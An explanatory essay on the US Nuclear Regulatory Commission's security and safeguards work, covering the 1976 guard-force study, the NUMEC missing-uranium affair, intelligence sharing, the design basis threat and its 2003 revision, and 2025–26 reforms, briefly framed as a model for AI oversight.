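# How the Nuclear Regulatory Commission handles nuclear security and safeguards, and what it offers as a model for AI oversight

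## The NRC and its security duties

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the United States agency that licenses civilian nuclear power plants, the factories that make their fuel, and many of the companies and hospitals that use radioactive material. It also decides how licence holders ("licensees") must protect their sites and material against theft, sabotage and terrorism. The NRC is a civilian body that employs no guard force and collects no intelligence, so its security work consists largely of deciding what threats private companies must defend against, requiring them to do so, and checking that they do. Police, intelligence agencies and the military handle the rest. A regulator of advanced AI might well be in a similar position, with private firms holding the dangerous technology and the state's security services holding most of the knowledge about who wants to misuse it.

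Until 1975 a single agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, made material for nuclear weapons, promoted nuclear power and regulated it. Congress found that regulation should be separate from the commission's other work, and abolished the agency in the *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974*. Weapons work and research went to a new Energy Research and Development Administration, whose functions the Department of Energy took over in 1977. Licensing and regulation went to the NRC, whose *Annual Report 1975* covers its activities from 19 January of that year.

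Five commissioners head the NRC. The president appoints them, with the Senate's consent, to staggered five-year terms, and no more than three may belong to one party. The president can change the chairman at will, but under the Act the grounds for removing a commissioner are inefficiency, neglect of duty and malfeasance. Each commissioner has one vote and a right to see all information that bears on the job. That right matters a good deal in security, because the commissioners must vote on what licensees have to do, and the evidence is often secret.

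Most of the NRC's powers come from an older statute, the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, which bars it from granting a reactor licence if it judges that doing so would harm public health and safety or the "common defense and security". Congress made the security duty more concrete in 1974, when it charged the NRC with safeguards against "threats, thefts, and sabotage" at licensed facilities. (In American domestic usage, "safeguards" means measures against theft, diversion and sabotage, while in international usage it means checks that nobody is diverting material to weapons.) On a 2004 web page, *Nuclear Security and Safeguards*, the NRC said the two Acts also gave it a duty to keep the government able to make and enforce agreements with other nations on special nuclear material, the legal term for plutonium, uranium-233 and enriched uranium.

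At a power plant, the two duties mostly overlap. A saboteur there would try to expose the public to radiation by melting the reactor core or damaging the spent fuel, and the NRC's safety engineers already work to prevent such exposure. The duties differ at, for example, the private plants that make fuel for the Navy's reactors, where a thief might steal material for a bomb without harming anyone nearby.

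### Licences, rules, orders and inspections

A company that wants to run a nuclear power plant must first write a security plan and get the NRC's approval. The plan sets out how the company will defend the site against the "design basis threat", the NRC's description of the attackers a licensee must be able to defend against. According to *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the NRC writes the threat standard, and each licensee designs and pays for its own site's defence.

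Rules bind every licensee of a given kind. The NRC publishes a draft, takes public comments and then votes on a final text. The rules on guarding plants and material are in part 73 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 73).

An order is quicker than a rule because it can bind named licensees at once, without a public rulemaking. The NRC relied heavily on orders after the attacks of September 11, 2001. For instance, it raised the threat standard by order in April 2003 but did not approve the matching rule until January 2007, according to Holt and Andrews's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* (2008), a Congressional Research Service report.

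Inspectors then compare what a plant does with what its plan and the rules require. GAO noted that on one such visit they found malfunctioning detection equipment. The NRC also runs force-on-force exercises, in which a mock attack force tries to get past the guards and reach the equipment that keeps the reactor safe. Since 2005 the law has required these exercises at each power plant at least every three years.

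### Who guards what

The licensee provides security inside the fence. A power plant has an outer buffer that the owner controls, then a "protected area" that only some employees and monitored visitors may enter, and within that a "vital area" with further barriers. The guards work for the owner or for a security contractor. Holt and Andrews gave the industry's count of more than 5,000 guards at the country's 65 plant sites, or about 75 a site. Those guards were spread over several shifts, and the rule then in force required at least five armed guards to be available at any moment, which critics thought was too few.

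The federal government rarely regulates how private guards train. The Congressional Research Service (2004) found that, among the people guarding critical infrastructure, only airport screeners and nuclear guards had to meet federal training requirements. By then, Congress had made most airport screeners federal employees, while nuclear guards remained privately employed.

Outside the fence, the government is responsible for security. Local police should help the guards in an attack, and the NRC plans the wider response with the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), the Department of Homeland Security, the Federal Aviation Administration and state authorities. The government is also responsible for stopping some attackers wherever they appear. The NRC left aircraft out of its 2007 rule on the threat standard, arguing that active defence against them was a job for other federal bodies, including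 the military. A 1967 regulation, 10 CFR 50.13, also excuses reactor licensees from defending against an "enemy of the United States".

The Department of Energy protects its own weapons sites, an arrangement the 1974 Act did not change. In an audit from the early 1990s, the department estimated its safeguards and security costs for fiscal year 1992 at $1.2 billion, more than triple the figure for 1982. The nuclear industry's trade body told GAO that all the power plants together had spent a little over $1.2 billion on security improvements between September 2001 and early 2006. The comparison is rough, since the first figure is the full cost for one year and the second covers only improvements over several years, but it suggests why a government might prefer that licensees pay.

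### The 1976 decision against a federal guard force

Earlier studies and hearings had raised doubts about safeguards in the nuclear industry, and some people had suggested that the stakes called for federal forces rather than private guards. In the 1974 Act, Congress therefore told the NRC to assess within a year whether it needed a security agency of its own and whether it could set one up. The NRC sent its *Security Agency Study* (NUREG-0015) to Congress in August 1976. The study was the first explicit decision on whether the civilian nuclear regulator should run a security force.

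The staff answered no, after comparing a hypothetical federal force with a hypothetical private one that the NRC had upgraded through tougher rules. They used 16 criteria, ranging from physical fitness and alertness to arrest powers and liaison with police, and expected no significant difference on 13 of them. They reasoned that a guard's quality depends on screening, training, weapons and clear instructions, all of which a regulator can require of a private employer. The other three criteria were command in a crisis, fit with the normal running of the plant, and adherence to requirements. With federal guards, it might be unclear in an emergency whether they or the plant's managers were in charge. The staff thought the arguments here might even favour private guards, but did not claim an overall advantage for either side.

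The staff also feared, reasonably, that having its own guard force would change the character of the NRC. The agency had about 2,250 employees. It would have needed about 6,000 guards and perhaps 1,000 support staff to protect the industry that planners expected within a decade or so, with 150 reactors and 10 fuel facilities. Roughly three in four of its people would then have worked for the guard force. Checking private guards more often looked far cheaper, at about $1 million a year at first and about $4 million by 1985. But the staff never compared the costs of NRC and private guards, and assumed that a guard of a given quality costs about the same whoever employs him.

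Using either federal or private guards raised legal problems. Federal police power had traditionally covered federal crimes and federal property, so federal guards at private plants would have taken on a role that belonged to the states. The NRC could arm its employees only for their "official duties", and Congress would have had to pass a new law to let them guard plants. Private guards could not carry automatic weapons without federal legislation, and state law governed when they could shoot. Congress did not add provisions on nuclear guards' firearms until 2005. The study became part of the legal basis for armed private guards. The NRC cited it in a later letter to Carl Walske, defending the requirement that certain facilities have deadly force available, which he had questioned.

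The staff worried most about reinforcements. They considered standing response teams from the Defense Department, the U.S. Marshals Service, the FBI and other agencies, and decided that each would distort its own agency's main mission. Local police would come, but nobody could promise that they would arrive in strength within minutes. The staff concluded that a site's guards, barriers and alarms had to be able to hold off an attack without outside help for a while, and that the NRC should require licensees to show that theirs could. They also trusted barriers and alarms more than guards of any kind, because they knew of no ready way to keep guards alert through long uneventful periods.

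The study mainly compared federal guards with private ones. *Issues Related to Choosing a Guard Force Structure*, a paper on the same choice, included a third option, in which a plant would hire local police officers, much as airports did for their armed guards. That might have eased the problem of arrest powers without enlarging the NRC.

The study's central argument is sensible, but its evidence consisted of judgments about hypothetical guards, made by the agency that would have had to take on the extra 7,000 people. The staff also declined to assess whether existing security was adequate, leaving that to other reviews. Their conclusion held only if the NRC had strict rules and enforced them strictly. Eight months later, GAO published *Security at Nuclear Powerplants, at Best, Inadequate* (Keller, 1977). GAO's auditors had visited six plants, thought that security at every one could be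 inadequate, and faulted the NRC for failing to act decisively. Their findings show that the study's condition was still unmet in the spring of 1977, though not that federal guards would have done better.

### Executive Order 14300

After 2001 the NRC's critics mostly wanted it to increase security, and to do so faster, but in 2025 the pressure reversed. On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. He argued that the NRC had throttled nuclear power by trying to shield Americans from the most remote risks, and he set a goal of quadrupling the country's nuclear capacity by 2050. The order makes it part of the NRC's mission to facilitate nuclear power while ensuring safety. Congress had given him a basis for this in 2024, when it directed the agency not to limit nuclear energy unnecessarily. He also told the NRC to cut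 staff, reorganise around faster licensing, and rewrite its regulations wholesale, with final texts due by 23 November 2026.

The order addresses plant security in one clause, Section 5(g), which directs the NRC to revise its reactor security rules to "reduce unnecessary burdens and be responsive to credible risks". It defines neither phrase. The threat standard already reflects a judgment about which attacks are credible enough for a private company to prepare for, so an instruction to focus on credible risks could change almost nothing or a great deal, depending on who makes that judgment and on what evidence.

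The NRC (2026) first responded on 23 June, when it proposed replacing many of its detailed security requirements with standards for the results licensees must achieve. Chairman Ho Nieh argued that the old rules reflected past threats and that the new ones would remove burdens "without compromising security". The NRC does not appear to have issued a final version by the November deadline.

The NRC has to carry out the change while it is reorganizing and losing staff. *NRC Reorganization Aligns Staff to Changes in Commission's Strategic Direction*, by the law firm Morgan Lewis, described a plan to dissolve the separate security office that the NRC created in 2002 and spread its work among other offices. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the people leaving were "the very senior, most experienced folks", FedScoop reported in *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor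 license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. He was speaking of the NRC as a whole, and it is unclear how many of them worked on security.

The 1976 study assumed that a civilian agency with good rules and stubborn inspectors can get private companies to defend dangerous sites about as well as the government could. Thirty years later, GAO was still cautious about the results. It credited the plants with considerable efforts after 2001 but thought it too early to conclude that every site could defeat the attackers described in the threat standard, because the NRC had run its new mock attacks at only 20 of the 65 sites by November 2005.

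## How intelligence reaches the NRC

Since the late 1970s, NRC staff trained in threat assessment have read other agencies' intelligence and advised the commissioners on what licensees should prepare for. GAO studied their work in 2006 and found that they followed terrorist activity worldwide through written reports and secure databases, searching for specific references to nuclear power plants. They also noted which weapons, equipment and tactics terrorists had acquired, and considered how a group might use them against a U.S. plant.

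Twice a year the staff report to the commissioners on the threat and recommend any changes to the design basis threat. If something important changes between reports, they tell the commissioners at once. The staff also check with the intelligence agencies to make sure they have seen all the relevant information. The commissioners have some contacts of their own, and told GAO that intelligence agencies had given them information directly before they voted on the design basis threat in 2003.

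The NRC does not expect these channels to warn of a particular attack. In 2003 the commissioners endorsed the staff's working assumption that there might be a general warning but no specific one, so a plant's guards have to be ready every day.

### Screening a threat

In 1999 the staff began to develop criteria for deciding which "adversary characteristics" to recommend, because they wanted their advice to be more predictable and consistent. An adversary characteristic is a single feature of an attack, such as the number of attackers, a type of weapon or the size of a vehicle bomb.

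They start by reviewing the intelligence reports and removing attacker characteristics that need no further study. Some are already in the threat standard. Others are more typical of a foreign military than of a terrorist group, and the NRC does not require private guards to defend against foreign militaries.

For each characteristic that remains, the staff ask who has used it. They distinguish groups that are transnational or active in the United States from those that operate only in other countries. Then they look at where it was used. The NRC reasons that plotters in a stable country have more trouble keeping their plans secret and getting supplies than fighters in a civil war, so a weapon common in an insurgency may be a poor guide to what attackers could use against a U.S. plant.

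The staff also consider how often attackers have used the characteristic, and whether a group could buy what it needs on the open or black market. Finally, they examine the target, the tactics and the motive. Chechen rebels seized a Moscow theatre in October 2002, for example, but a theatre has much less security than a nuclear plant, so the same method may fail at a plant.

If questions remain, the staff ask the intelligence agencies for more information. They then decide what to recommend, their office reviews the analysis, and the commissioners vote. The commissioners don't have to follow the staff's advice, and in 2003 they removed two weapons that the staff had wanted to include.

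The staff must explain their judgments in a fixed order, but the process cannot supply missing evidence. GAO found that intelligence specific to nuclear plants was "very limited". The planners of the September 11 attacks had considered nuclear plants as targets, but neither the NRC nor the intelligence officials GAO interviewed knew of any current plan to attack one. Most terrorist attacks had happened abroad, against other kinds of target, so the staff had to reason by analogy from those.

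They based the number of attackers, for instance, on the size of known terrorist cells around the world. They rejected a larger number because a bigger cell would be more likely to be detected before it could attack. They also concluded that several cells, like those of September 11, would not necessarily attack the same plant. Intelligence and law enforcement officials told GAO that they had no information contradicting this assessment, but stressed that it was uncertain. The Department of Energy, which writes a threat standard for its own sites, based its number on similar intelligence, so its agreement with the NRC's approach is only weak confirmation.

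This reasoning has an obvious weakness, because the numbers of attackers in past attacks come mostly from attacks on poorly guarded targets. A group that wanted to get into a nuclear plant would know about the guards and might plan for them. But the staff had few alternatives, since the only direct evidence would have been a plot against a plant, and nobody had found one.

### The missing uranium at Apollo

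In its first years the NRC also had trouble getting intelligence that did exist. The intelligence concerned the Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation (NUMEC), which processed uranium into reactor products at Apollo, Pennsylvania. In the spring of 1965, the company could not account for some of its highly enriched uranium, the kind that can fuel a bomb. The usual figure is a little over 200 pounds, or about 94 kilograms.

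Congress asked GAO to investigate, and in 1967 GAO reported that it could not establish what had happened to the material. NUMEC's records were too poor to show when or how the uranium was lost, though the losses had probably built up over several years. Uranium can stick to pipes or leave with waste, and some officials thought this and bad bookkeeping explained the gap. Others suspected somebody had diverted the uranium to Israel for its weapons programme.

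All this happened before the NRC existed, but the answer mattered to the agency because it had to decide how well private companies should protect bomb-usable material. James Conran, an NRC engineer reviewing the existing safeguards regulations, thought he needed to know more about NUMEC to do his work. In October 1975 he began telling his superiors that the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), which had taken over the old commission's weapons work, was withholding information from him.

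*Inquiry into the Testimony of the Executive Director for Operations* (McTiernan, Nelson and colleagues, 1978) describes what happened next. McTiernan was the NRC's internal auditor and Nelson its general counsel, and their team interviewed 32 people. Kenneth Chapman, who ran the NRC's materials and safeguards office, told them he had telephoned Edward Giller at ERDA about Conran's complaint. Giller said he had turned Conran down because Conran did not appear to need the information, but that he would hand it over if Chapman insisted. Chapman did not insist, and Conran then took his concerns to the commissioners.

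An NRC manager ultimately decided that Conran would not get the file. ERDA had applied the "need to know" rule, under which even a person with the right clearance gets secret information only if the job requires it. The rule is reasonable, but in this case people who had not seen the NRC's work in detail had to judge what that work required. Conran, for his part, could not easily explain why he needed a file whose contents he did not know.

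### What the CIA told the commissioners

Partly because of Conran's complaints, Carl Duckett, a senior Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) official, briefed the commissioners and a few senior staff on NUMEC in February 1976. McTiernan and colleagues knew of no written or electronic record of what he said, and two former chairmen declined to discuss the substance with them. In 2011 the Institute for Research: Middle Eastern Policy, a research group critical of pro-Israel advocacy, was still asking the NRC for notes of the meeting (*Transcript/Meeting Notes*, 2011).

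People in the room disagreed about what they had heard. Commissioner Victor Gilinsky remembered Duckett saying that he thought a diversion had taken place. He also remembered Duckett saying that an earlier CIA director had told the president, who instructed him not to inform other federal agencies. Peter Strauss, then the NRC's general counsel, thought that if the CIA's information was accurate, the missing material, motive and opportunity made a strong circumstantial case. Commissioner Richard Kennedy heard a series of hypotheses and kept looking for the links between them. Chairman William Anders was skeptical of Duckett's account and wondered whether he was on a personal crusade, but found the matter serious enough to take to the White House.

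The staff who wrote and enforced the rules wanted more practical information. John Davis, from the inspection office, listened for facts about how uranium might have left the plant and said he heard none, though Strauss recalled some talk of a suitcase. Carl Builder, who ran the safeguards division, heard theories and a lot of "color", and did not think it was the kind of evidence on which to change a rule. Their complaint was fair, because a regulator needs to know which guard, gate or ledger failed, and the CIA was interested in whether Israel had obtained American uranium.

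The CIA's case was also hard to study afterwards. Strauss and Bryan Eagle, an assistant to the chairman, said that a packet of information was on the table, but that nobody from the NRC asked to keep it and the NRC had no adequate place to store such sensitive papers. Gilinsky did not remember a packet. An NRC official later went to the CIA, read two to four freshly typed pages with no heading, and learned little that was new.

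ERDA gave its own briefing on 25 February and reached a much clearer conclusion. Gilinsky recalled that ERDA's officials blamed poor accounting for the missing uranium. Anders recalled that they also said the FBI and the old Atomic Energy Commission disagreed with Duckett.

The briefings had little visible effect on the rules. Chapman and Builder reasoned that very senior American officials must have approved any diversion, and that it was therefore irrelevant to the design of ordinary safeguards. Their conclusion seems hasty. Even if officials in Washington had tolerated the removal of the uranium, the plant's accounts would still have failed to show where it went, and a thief without official approval could have used the same weakness. Gilinsky said that the commissioners took safeguards much more seriously afterwards, particularly the danger from insiders. In August 1977, though, the NRC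 told Congress that it had seen no need for immediate action after the briefing.

Conran's complaints led to an NRC task force, which also failed to get the evidence. In April 1977 an ERDA official confirmed to the task force that a joint file on Apollo existed, with material from the FBI, the CIA and the Atomic Energy Commission. As far as he knew, nobody at the NRC had seen it. He thought the task force did not need to know what was in it.

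### "No evidence"

The secrecy caused trouble in Congress. On 29 July 1977 Lee Gossick, who managed the NRC's staff, told a House subcommittee that the agency had no evidence that anyone had stolen a significant amount of special nuclear material. He had not attended the CIA's briefing. His colleagues gave various reasons for his absence, including that he did not handle such matters of substance at the time and so had no need to know.

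Gilinsky objected to the same phrase in a report on missing material the NRC was about to publish. At a meeting on 2 August, Clifford Smith, who had succeeded Chapman, replied that he had no evidence and assumed the commissioners would have given him any that existed. Gilinsky winced and said nothing, according to Smith's interview in NRC's *Inquiry into the Testimony of the Executive Director for Operations* (1978). The commissioners then took Smith and Robert Burnett, the new head of safeguards, into a small room, and Gilinsky told them about the CIA's suspicions. Smith left feeling he had learned nothing. Burnett, as Gilinsky remembered it, was more impressed, because he had just come from the intelligence world and knew people there did not reach such conclusions lightly.

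Six days later Gossick went further, telling a second subcommittee that the commission, fully aware of the CIA's briefing, held that there was no evidence of any diversion. In December Gilinsky wrote to the subcommittee's chairman that this had never been his view.

Much of the quarrel was over the word "evidence". Smith meant hard evidence, as opposed to speculation, while Gilinsky meant any information that bears on a question. Gilinsky's meaning is more useful to a regulator, which has to set protection levels before anyone can prove who might attack. The later screening process relies almost entirely on evidence in Gilinsky's sense.

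McTiernan and colleagues found that Gossick had not intended to mislead Congress, but that part of his August testimony was incorrect. They called the phrase "no evidence" ambiguous enough to mislead, and criticised the commissioners for giving the staff no guidance on it. They also blamed much of Gossick's difficulty on secrecy. Only a few people had heard the briefing, several had since left, and those who remained had not told him enough to judge whether his own statements were accurate.

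Chairman Joseph Hendrie had already written to Congress in December 1977 that, for regulatory purposes, the NRC had to assume a diversion could have occurred and design its safeguards accordingly. This was sensible, because the NRC could do it without settling what had happened at Apollo. But it would still have needed to know how somebody might have taken the material, and Congressman John Dingell complained that no agency had tried to work this out.

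### What remains in dispute

Conran had also said that there were other thefts, and the inquiry recommended that the NRC check. Smith (1978), in *Response to Recommendation from the OIA/OGC "Inquiry into the Testimony"*, reviewed 51 incidents on Conran's lists. In 44, he found only rumours or attempted swindles, no special nuclear material, or less than three grams of nuclear material. Of the other seven, one ended with the recovery of the material, and in two, investigators concluded that the material had been buried with waste. In the remaining four, nobody was sure where the material was. Two of these were small, involving a fuel rod and some fuel plates. The other two were large inventory differences from the 1960s, at NUMEC and at a fuel plant in Erwin, Tennessee. Smith reported no conclusive evidence that a diversion had or had not occurred at either plant.

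Smith's review suggests that most of Conran's list was weak. But Smith was not an impartial judge, because he had already told the inquiry that he saw no merit in the case against NUMEC. He also relied on old records that he admitted might be incomplete. He twice asked Conran for more information and got no reply.

GAO tried again in a secret report of December 1978, but could not say whether a diversion had taken place. The Department of Energy and the NRC cooperated fully, while the CIA and the FBI repeatedly refused to hand over documents, according to the Federation of American Scientists' summary, *GAO Report on the 1965 NUMEC Affair Declassified*. FBI agents told GAO's auditors that circumstantial information pointed to a diversion, but that there was no substantive proof. GAO's *Request for Information Relating to Report on Nuclear Diversion* (1979), a follow-up two months later, argued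 that the CIA and the FBI had no legal right to withhold most of the files, but conceded that GAO could not compel them to release the files.

Gilinsky returned to the case in a 2010 article with Roger Mattson, who had led the task force on Conran's complaints. With access to much more material than GAO had in 1978, they concluded that the circumstantial evidence pointed to Israel. They also counted the even larger unexplained losses after 1965. Mattson called for the FBI and the CIA to end their secrecy over the affair. In 2014 a government appeals panel released the NRC's inquiry, with some passages about Duckett's briefing still blacked out.

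The files now show that the CIA had serious suspicions, that at least one senior official there believed uranium had been diverted, and that the NRC's safeguards staff worked for years without seeing the evidence. They don't establish whether anyone took the uranium. Gilinsky and Mattson know the case well and their conclusion deserves weight, but they inferred it from circumstantial evidence, and the government agencies that investigated never endorsed it.

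### The security office, 2002 to 2026

The NRC had no single office for security until after September 11, 2001. Its reactor and materials offices shared most of the work. After reviewing its whole security programme, the agency combined this work in April 2002 in a new Office of Nuclear Security and Incident Response, which became its link to the intelligence agencies, the police and the Department of Homeland Security.

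The link was much firmer than the one Conran had known. According to the NRC's *Nuclear Security and Incident Response*, a staff directory last updated in November 2025, an Intelligence Liaison and Threat Assessment Branch gave the commissioners daily intelligence support. It quickly assessed whether reported threats were credible, followed cases of illicit trafficking, and reviewed the threat standard against events at home and abroad. It also ran the NRC's counterintelligence programme. Another branch looked after secure communications and the special rooms where cleared staff can read and discuss the most sensitive intelligence, whereas in 1976 the NRC had no suitable place to keep the CIA's papers.

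By then the office and two of its three divisions had acting directors, and four deputy posts were vacant, though the threat branch had a permanent chief. The shortage of permanent managers is weak evidence of how many analysts had left, but it came as the agency was deciding whether to keep the office.

In April 2026 the NRC announced plans to divide up its security office. The office's security programmes would move into the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation, which licenses existing reactors, and its inspection work into a new Office of the Chief Nuclear Reactor Inspector. The NRC aimed to finish by the middle of the summer. Morgan Lewis called the wider reorganisation the agency's most significant since 1987, and explained that the NRC cannot abolish offices that Congress created by statute. Morgan Lewis did not list the security office among these, and most of the office's legal duties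 had originally belonged to the reactor and materials offices.

The NRC's main argument for the plan was accountability. In its announcement, *Changes Ahead*, the NRC said that staff would have a more direct reporting chain and that each line of business would have a single point of responsibility. Licensing and inspection staff would also coordinate from the start of a project. The NRC expected the change to bring efficiencies that both Executive Order 14300 and the ADVANCE Act of 2024 had called for. The argument has some merit. A company designing a new reactor can save a lot of money by planning for security early, while it can still change the building's layout, and that is easier if the security reviewers work beside the licensing staff.

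Critics feared that the NRC would watch plants less closely. Camacho (2026), in *NRC weighs slashing inspections as part of a wider agency shake-up*, reported from internal documents that the same plans included fewer safety and security inspections at power plants. But staff members told him they saw the reorganisation more as a bureaucratic and political exercise than as a change to their daily work. Fewer inspections would reduce oversight, but moving the same people to a different office might not if they keep their access to intelligence and to the commissioners.

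The threat assessment staff have probably moved to the reactor licensing office. The NRC's *Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2026) assigns that office most of the security functions that do not involve oversight, and Morgan Lewis described a new Security Programs division there. The threat assessment branch reads intelligence rather than conducting inspections, so it seems to belong in that division, although it used to share a division with the staff who oversaw inspections and mock attacks.

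If so, the move makes it harder to keep threat assessment separate from dealings with industry. In 2006 GAO criticised the NRC for having its threat analysts collect the industry's comments on the threat standard while they were still assessing the intelligence. GAO wanted a different office to deal with industry, and the NRC agreed that it should at least finish the initial analysis first. Analysts inside the licensing office would work among colleagues who deal with reactor companies every day, and would answer to managers under pressure to approve applications quickly. A separate office did not protect them in 2003, so losing it may not be decisive, but the NRC will have to find another way to keep the two jobs apart.

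The analysts also cover fuel plants and users of radioactive material, which face threats of theft that power plants mostly do not. A different office licenses them, and its staff will now depend on the reactor office for intelligence.

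## The design basis threat: what operators must be able to defend against

The NRC's threat analysts and commissioners work towards a single legal text, the "design basis threat", which has been in the NRC's regulations since 1979. It describes the attackers that licensees must defend against "with high assurance", as the NRC puts it in its FAQ on the standard.

The public, general version of the threat, as in force in July 2026, is in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Purpose and scope*. It described attackers who are well trained, including in military skills, and willing to kill or be killed. They know enough about the plant to identify the equipment or locations that matter. They may carry explosives, incapacitating agents, and silenced automatic weapons accurate at long range. Someone inside the plant may give them information, or may open doors, disable alarms and join the fighting.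 They can come by land or water, and can time a truck or boat bomb to go off during their assault. The licensee must be ready for a single group at one entry point, several groups at different points, and individuals who attack separately. It must also defend against a threat from inside the plant and a cyber attack.

The threat standard has two versions. One covers radiological sabotage, a deliberate act that could expose the public to radiation. It applies to power plants and to "Category I" fuel plants, which hold enough bomb-usable material to need the strictest protection. The other covers theft of that material and generally applies only to Category I plants. The public wording of the two versions is almost identical, but the secret details differ, and GAO found that the NRC demands more of the Category I plants. The NRC reasoned that theft of enough material for a bomb could lead to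 much more harm than sabotage at a power plant. It also expected thieves to need greater capabilities than saboteurs willing to die, because thieves have to get out as well as in.

Some sites with bomb-usable material are not subject to either version. Research reactors may hold Category I quantities of highly enriched uranium, and two commenters on the NRC's 2007 revision wanted them to meet the same standard as any other Category I site. The NRC refused, arguing that most of these reactors hold little material, in a form that is hard to handle or disperse, and that those still using highly enriched uranium were scheduled or intended to switch to a less dangerous fuel.

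The public text doesn't specify the number of attackers, the bomb size or the full list of weapons. The NRC keeps these details in "adversary characteristics documents", which only people with clearance and a need to know may read. *Design Basis Threat* (2007), the NRC notice that introduced the current wording, explains that the agency can update these documents without changing the regulation, as long as the new details fit the public text.

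### The private operator's share

NRC staff look at tactics that potential attackers have used, discussed or trained for, rather than trying to describe the worst possible attack, because there is no limit to the attacks people can imagine. The commissioners then decide which of these tactics a private guard force can reasonably be expected to defend against. The threat standard therefore reflects both a judgment about terrorists and a decision about which attacks companies must handle and which are left to the government. If a weapon is missing from the standard, an outsider cannot tell whether the NRC thinks terrorists are unlikely to use it or thinks somebody else should deal with it.

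The NRC has also limited what guards must do to defend a plant. They have to stop attackers from destroying or disabling vital equipment. In 2003 the commissioners confirmed that guards do not have to "defeat" the attackers, since this might call for offensive tactics that the law does not allow private guards to use.

If a force stronger than the design basis threat attacks, the NRC expects the guards to keep fighting, with less and less effect, while the police and federal agencies bring whatever help they can. Several commenters on the draft 2007 rule wanted the NRC to define exactly where the company's responsibility ends and the government's begins. The NRC answered that such a boundary was neither possible nor desirable, and that it was better for companies and agencies to plan a joint response. Joint planning is sensible, but it doesn't require leaving the boundary undefined. Nobody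 has as definite a duty to prepare for the next larger attack as the company has to prepare for the design basis threat.

This matters because licensees build their defences around the threat standard. GAO warned that a plant's ability to repel a real attack depends largely on how closely the attack resembles the one in the standard. During one mock attack, guards left the outdoor posts covering a breach in the perimeter once they had accounted for as many attackers as the standard included.

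### The enemy-of-the-United-States rule

The oldest limit on a reactor owner's duties is 10 CFR 50.13, which predates both the NRC and the threat standard. Judge McGowan (1968) described its origin in *Paul Siegel, Petitioner, v. Atomic Energy Commission and United States of America*. In 1966 Florida Power & Light asked the Atomic Energy Commission for permission to build two reactors at Turkey Point, about 25 miles south of Miami. Paul Siegel, a Miami resident who represented himself, asked to join the licensing hearing because he feared an attack from Cuba. He argued that the world situation in 1967 was irrelevant because the reactors would run from about 1970 to 2011.

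The hearing board let Siegel take part, but asked the commission whether it should consider enemy attack at all. The commission told the board not to, explaining that it had never required special design features against enemy attack and that on 9 February 1967 it had approved a draft regulation to make this practice explicit. The regulation, which took effect on 26 October, excuses reactor owners from providing design features or other measures against attacks and destructive acts by an enemy of the United States.

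The commission reasoned that defending the country was a job for the military and the internal security agencies, and that it was impractical to design a reactor to withstand the full range of modern weapons. The same was true of other vital industries, so the whole nation shared the risk. The commission also thought it unwise to discuss defences in public hearings because much of the relevant information was secret.

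Siegel challenged both the construction permits and the regulation, and on 6 August 1968 the federal appeals court in Washington rejected both challenges. McGowan read "common defense and security" in the Atomic Energy Act to mean keeping nuclear material available to the military, secure against loss, and away from disloyal people. He read "health and safety" to mean protection from industrial accidents. He thought that requiring every applicant to show that its plant could withstand foreign enemies throughout its life would make it impossible to develop civilian nuclear power, which Congress had plainly wanted. The court held that the commission had the authority to leave enemy attack out of its licensing decisions, without finding that Turkey Point would survive one.

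The NRC later traced the regulation to concerns that Cuba might attack plants in Florida. That is broadly right, but according to the court, it was Siegel who had this fear, and the commission said the regulation described what it had always done.

The regulation became awkward once terrorists were the main worry, because it covers an enemy who is "a foreign government or other person", which, read literally, could include al-Qaeda. In 2003 the NRC did not use it to excuse plants from defending against terrorists, but the industry cited it to argue that plants should not have to defend against particular weapons. The commissioners asked their lawyers for a paper setting out when an attack counts as the work of an enemy of the United States. The lawyers wrote an analysis, but it was not a decision paper for the commissioners to approve, and GAO found no agreed definition in the voting records.

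In 2007 the NRC tried to separate the threat standard from the 1967 regulation. It said the regulation was mainly about attacks that typically only a foreign military could carry out, whereas the threat standard lists attackers' capabilities, regardless of who they are or who sponsors them. An attack can therefore exceed the standard without being the work of an enemy of the United States. On this basis, the NRC rejected the industry's argument that any tougher standard would conflict with the regulation. It also noted that private guards might become able to handle greater threats in future.

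### The 2003 revision

Before 2003 the NRC had changed the power-plant standard only once, when it added a vehicle bomb. The 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center and a vehicle intrusion at a nuclear plant that same year prompted the change. After September 11, 2001, the NRC began a much broader revision. GAO later reconstructed the process by comparing the drafts, reading the commissioners' votes, and interviewing staff and three of the four commissioners who had taken part.

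In January 2003 the staff sent a draft to licensees, the Nuclear Energy Institute (the industry's trade body), other federal agencies and the affected states. The staff asked the industry what a private guard force could reasonably defend against, what the defences would cost and how long they would take to install. The institute objected to the size of the vehicle bomb, some of the weapons and the inclusion of an insider who takes part in the violence.

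The staff then reduced the vehicle bomb in the draft to the size that the institute had proposed. They explained that terrorists had rarely used bombs as large as the one in the January draft, and that it would not be "reasonable or practical" to include one. They also dropped several weapons, either because attackers had rarely used them in armed assaults or because terrorists had used them infrequently even though they were widely available. But the staff refused to drop the violent insider or one weapon that terrorists had used all over the world since the 1970s.

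In April the staff sent the commissioners their final recommendations, with an updated threat assessment and a summary of the industry's cost estimates. The commissioners voted, and on 29 April the NRC put the new standard into effect by order.

| Feature | Staff proposal | Industry objection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | An increase, within the range of most known terrorist cells | None in GAO's account | Commissioners accepted the staff's number |
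| Vehicle bomb | A larger bomb than in the old standard | A bomb that size was improbable, the authorities would probably detect it, and some sites had too little land to keep it at a safe distance | Staff adopted the industry's smaller size, and commissioners agreed |
| Weapons | A longer list | One weapon would make the plants' bullet-resistant shielding obsolete. Another would cost $1 million to $7 million per site at first and up to $2 million a year after that | Staff dropped several weapons, and commissioners removed two more |
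| Insider | A passive or active helper, who might be violent | No cost-effective defence: $2 million to $8 million per site for equipment and $5 million a year for extra personnel | Staff kept the active insider. Commissioners let plants use employee screening and monitoring to make one less likely |
| Weight each attacker carries | A maximum drawn from the experience of NRC staff and contractors | None in GAO's account | Commissioners lowered the maximum |

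The costs in the table are the industry's own estimates. If all 65 sites had needed the extra personnel to guard against a violent insider, the cost would have been about $325 million a year, more than a quarter of what the industry reported spending on all its security improvements from September 2001 to early 2006.

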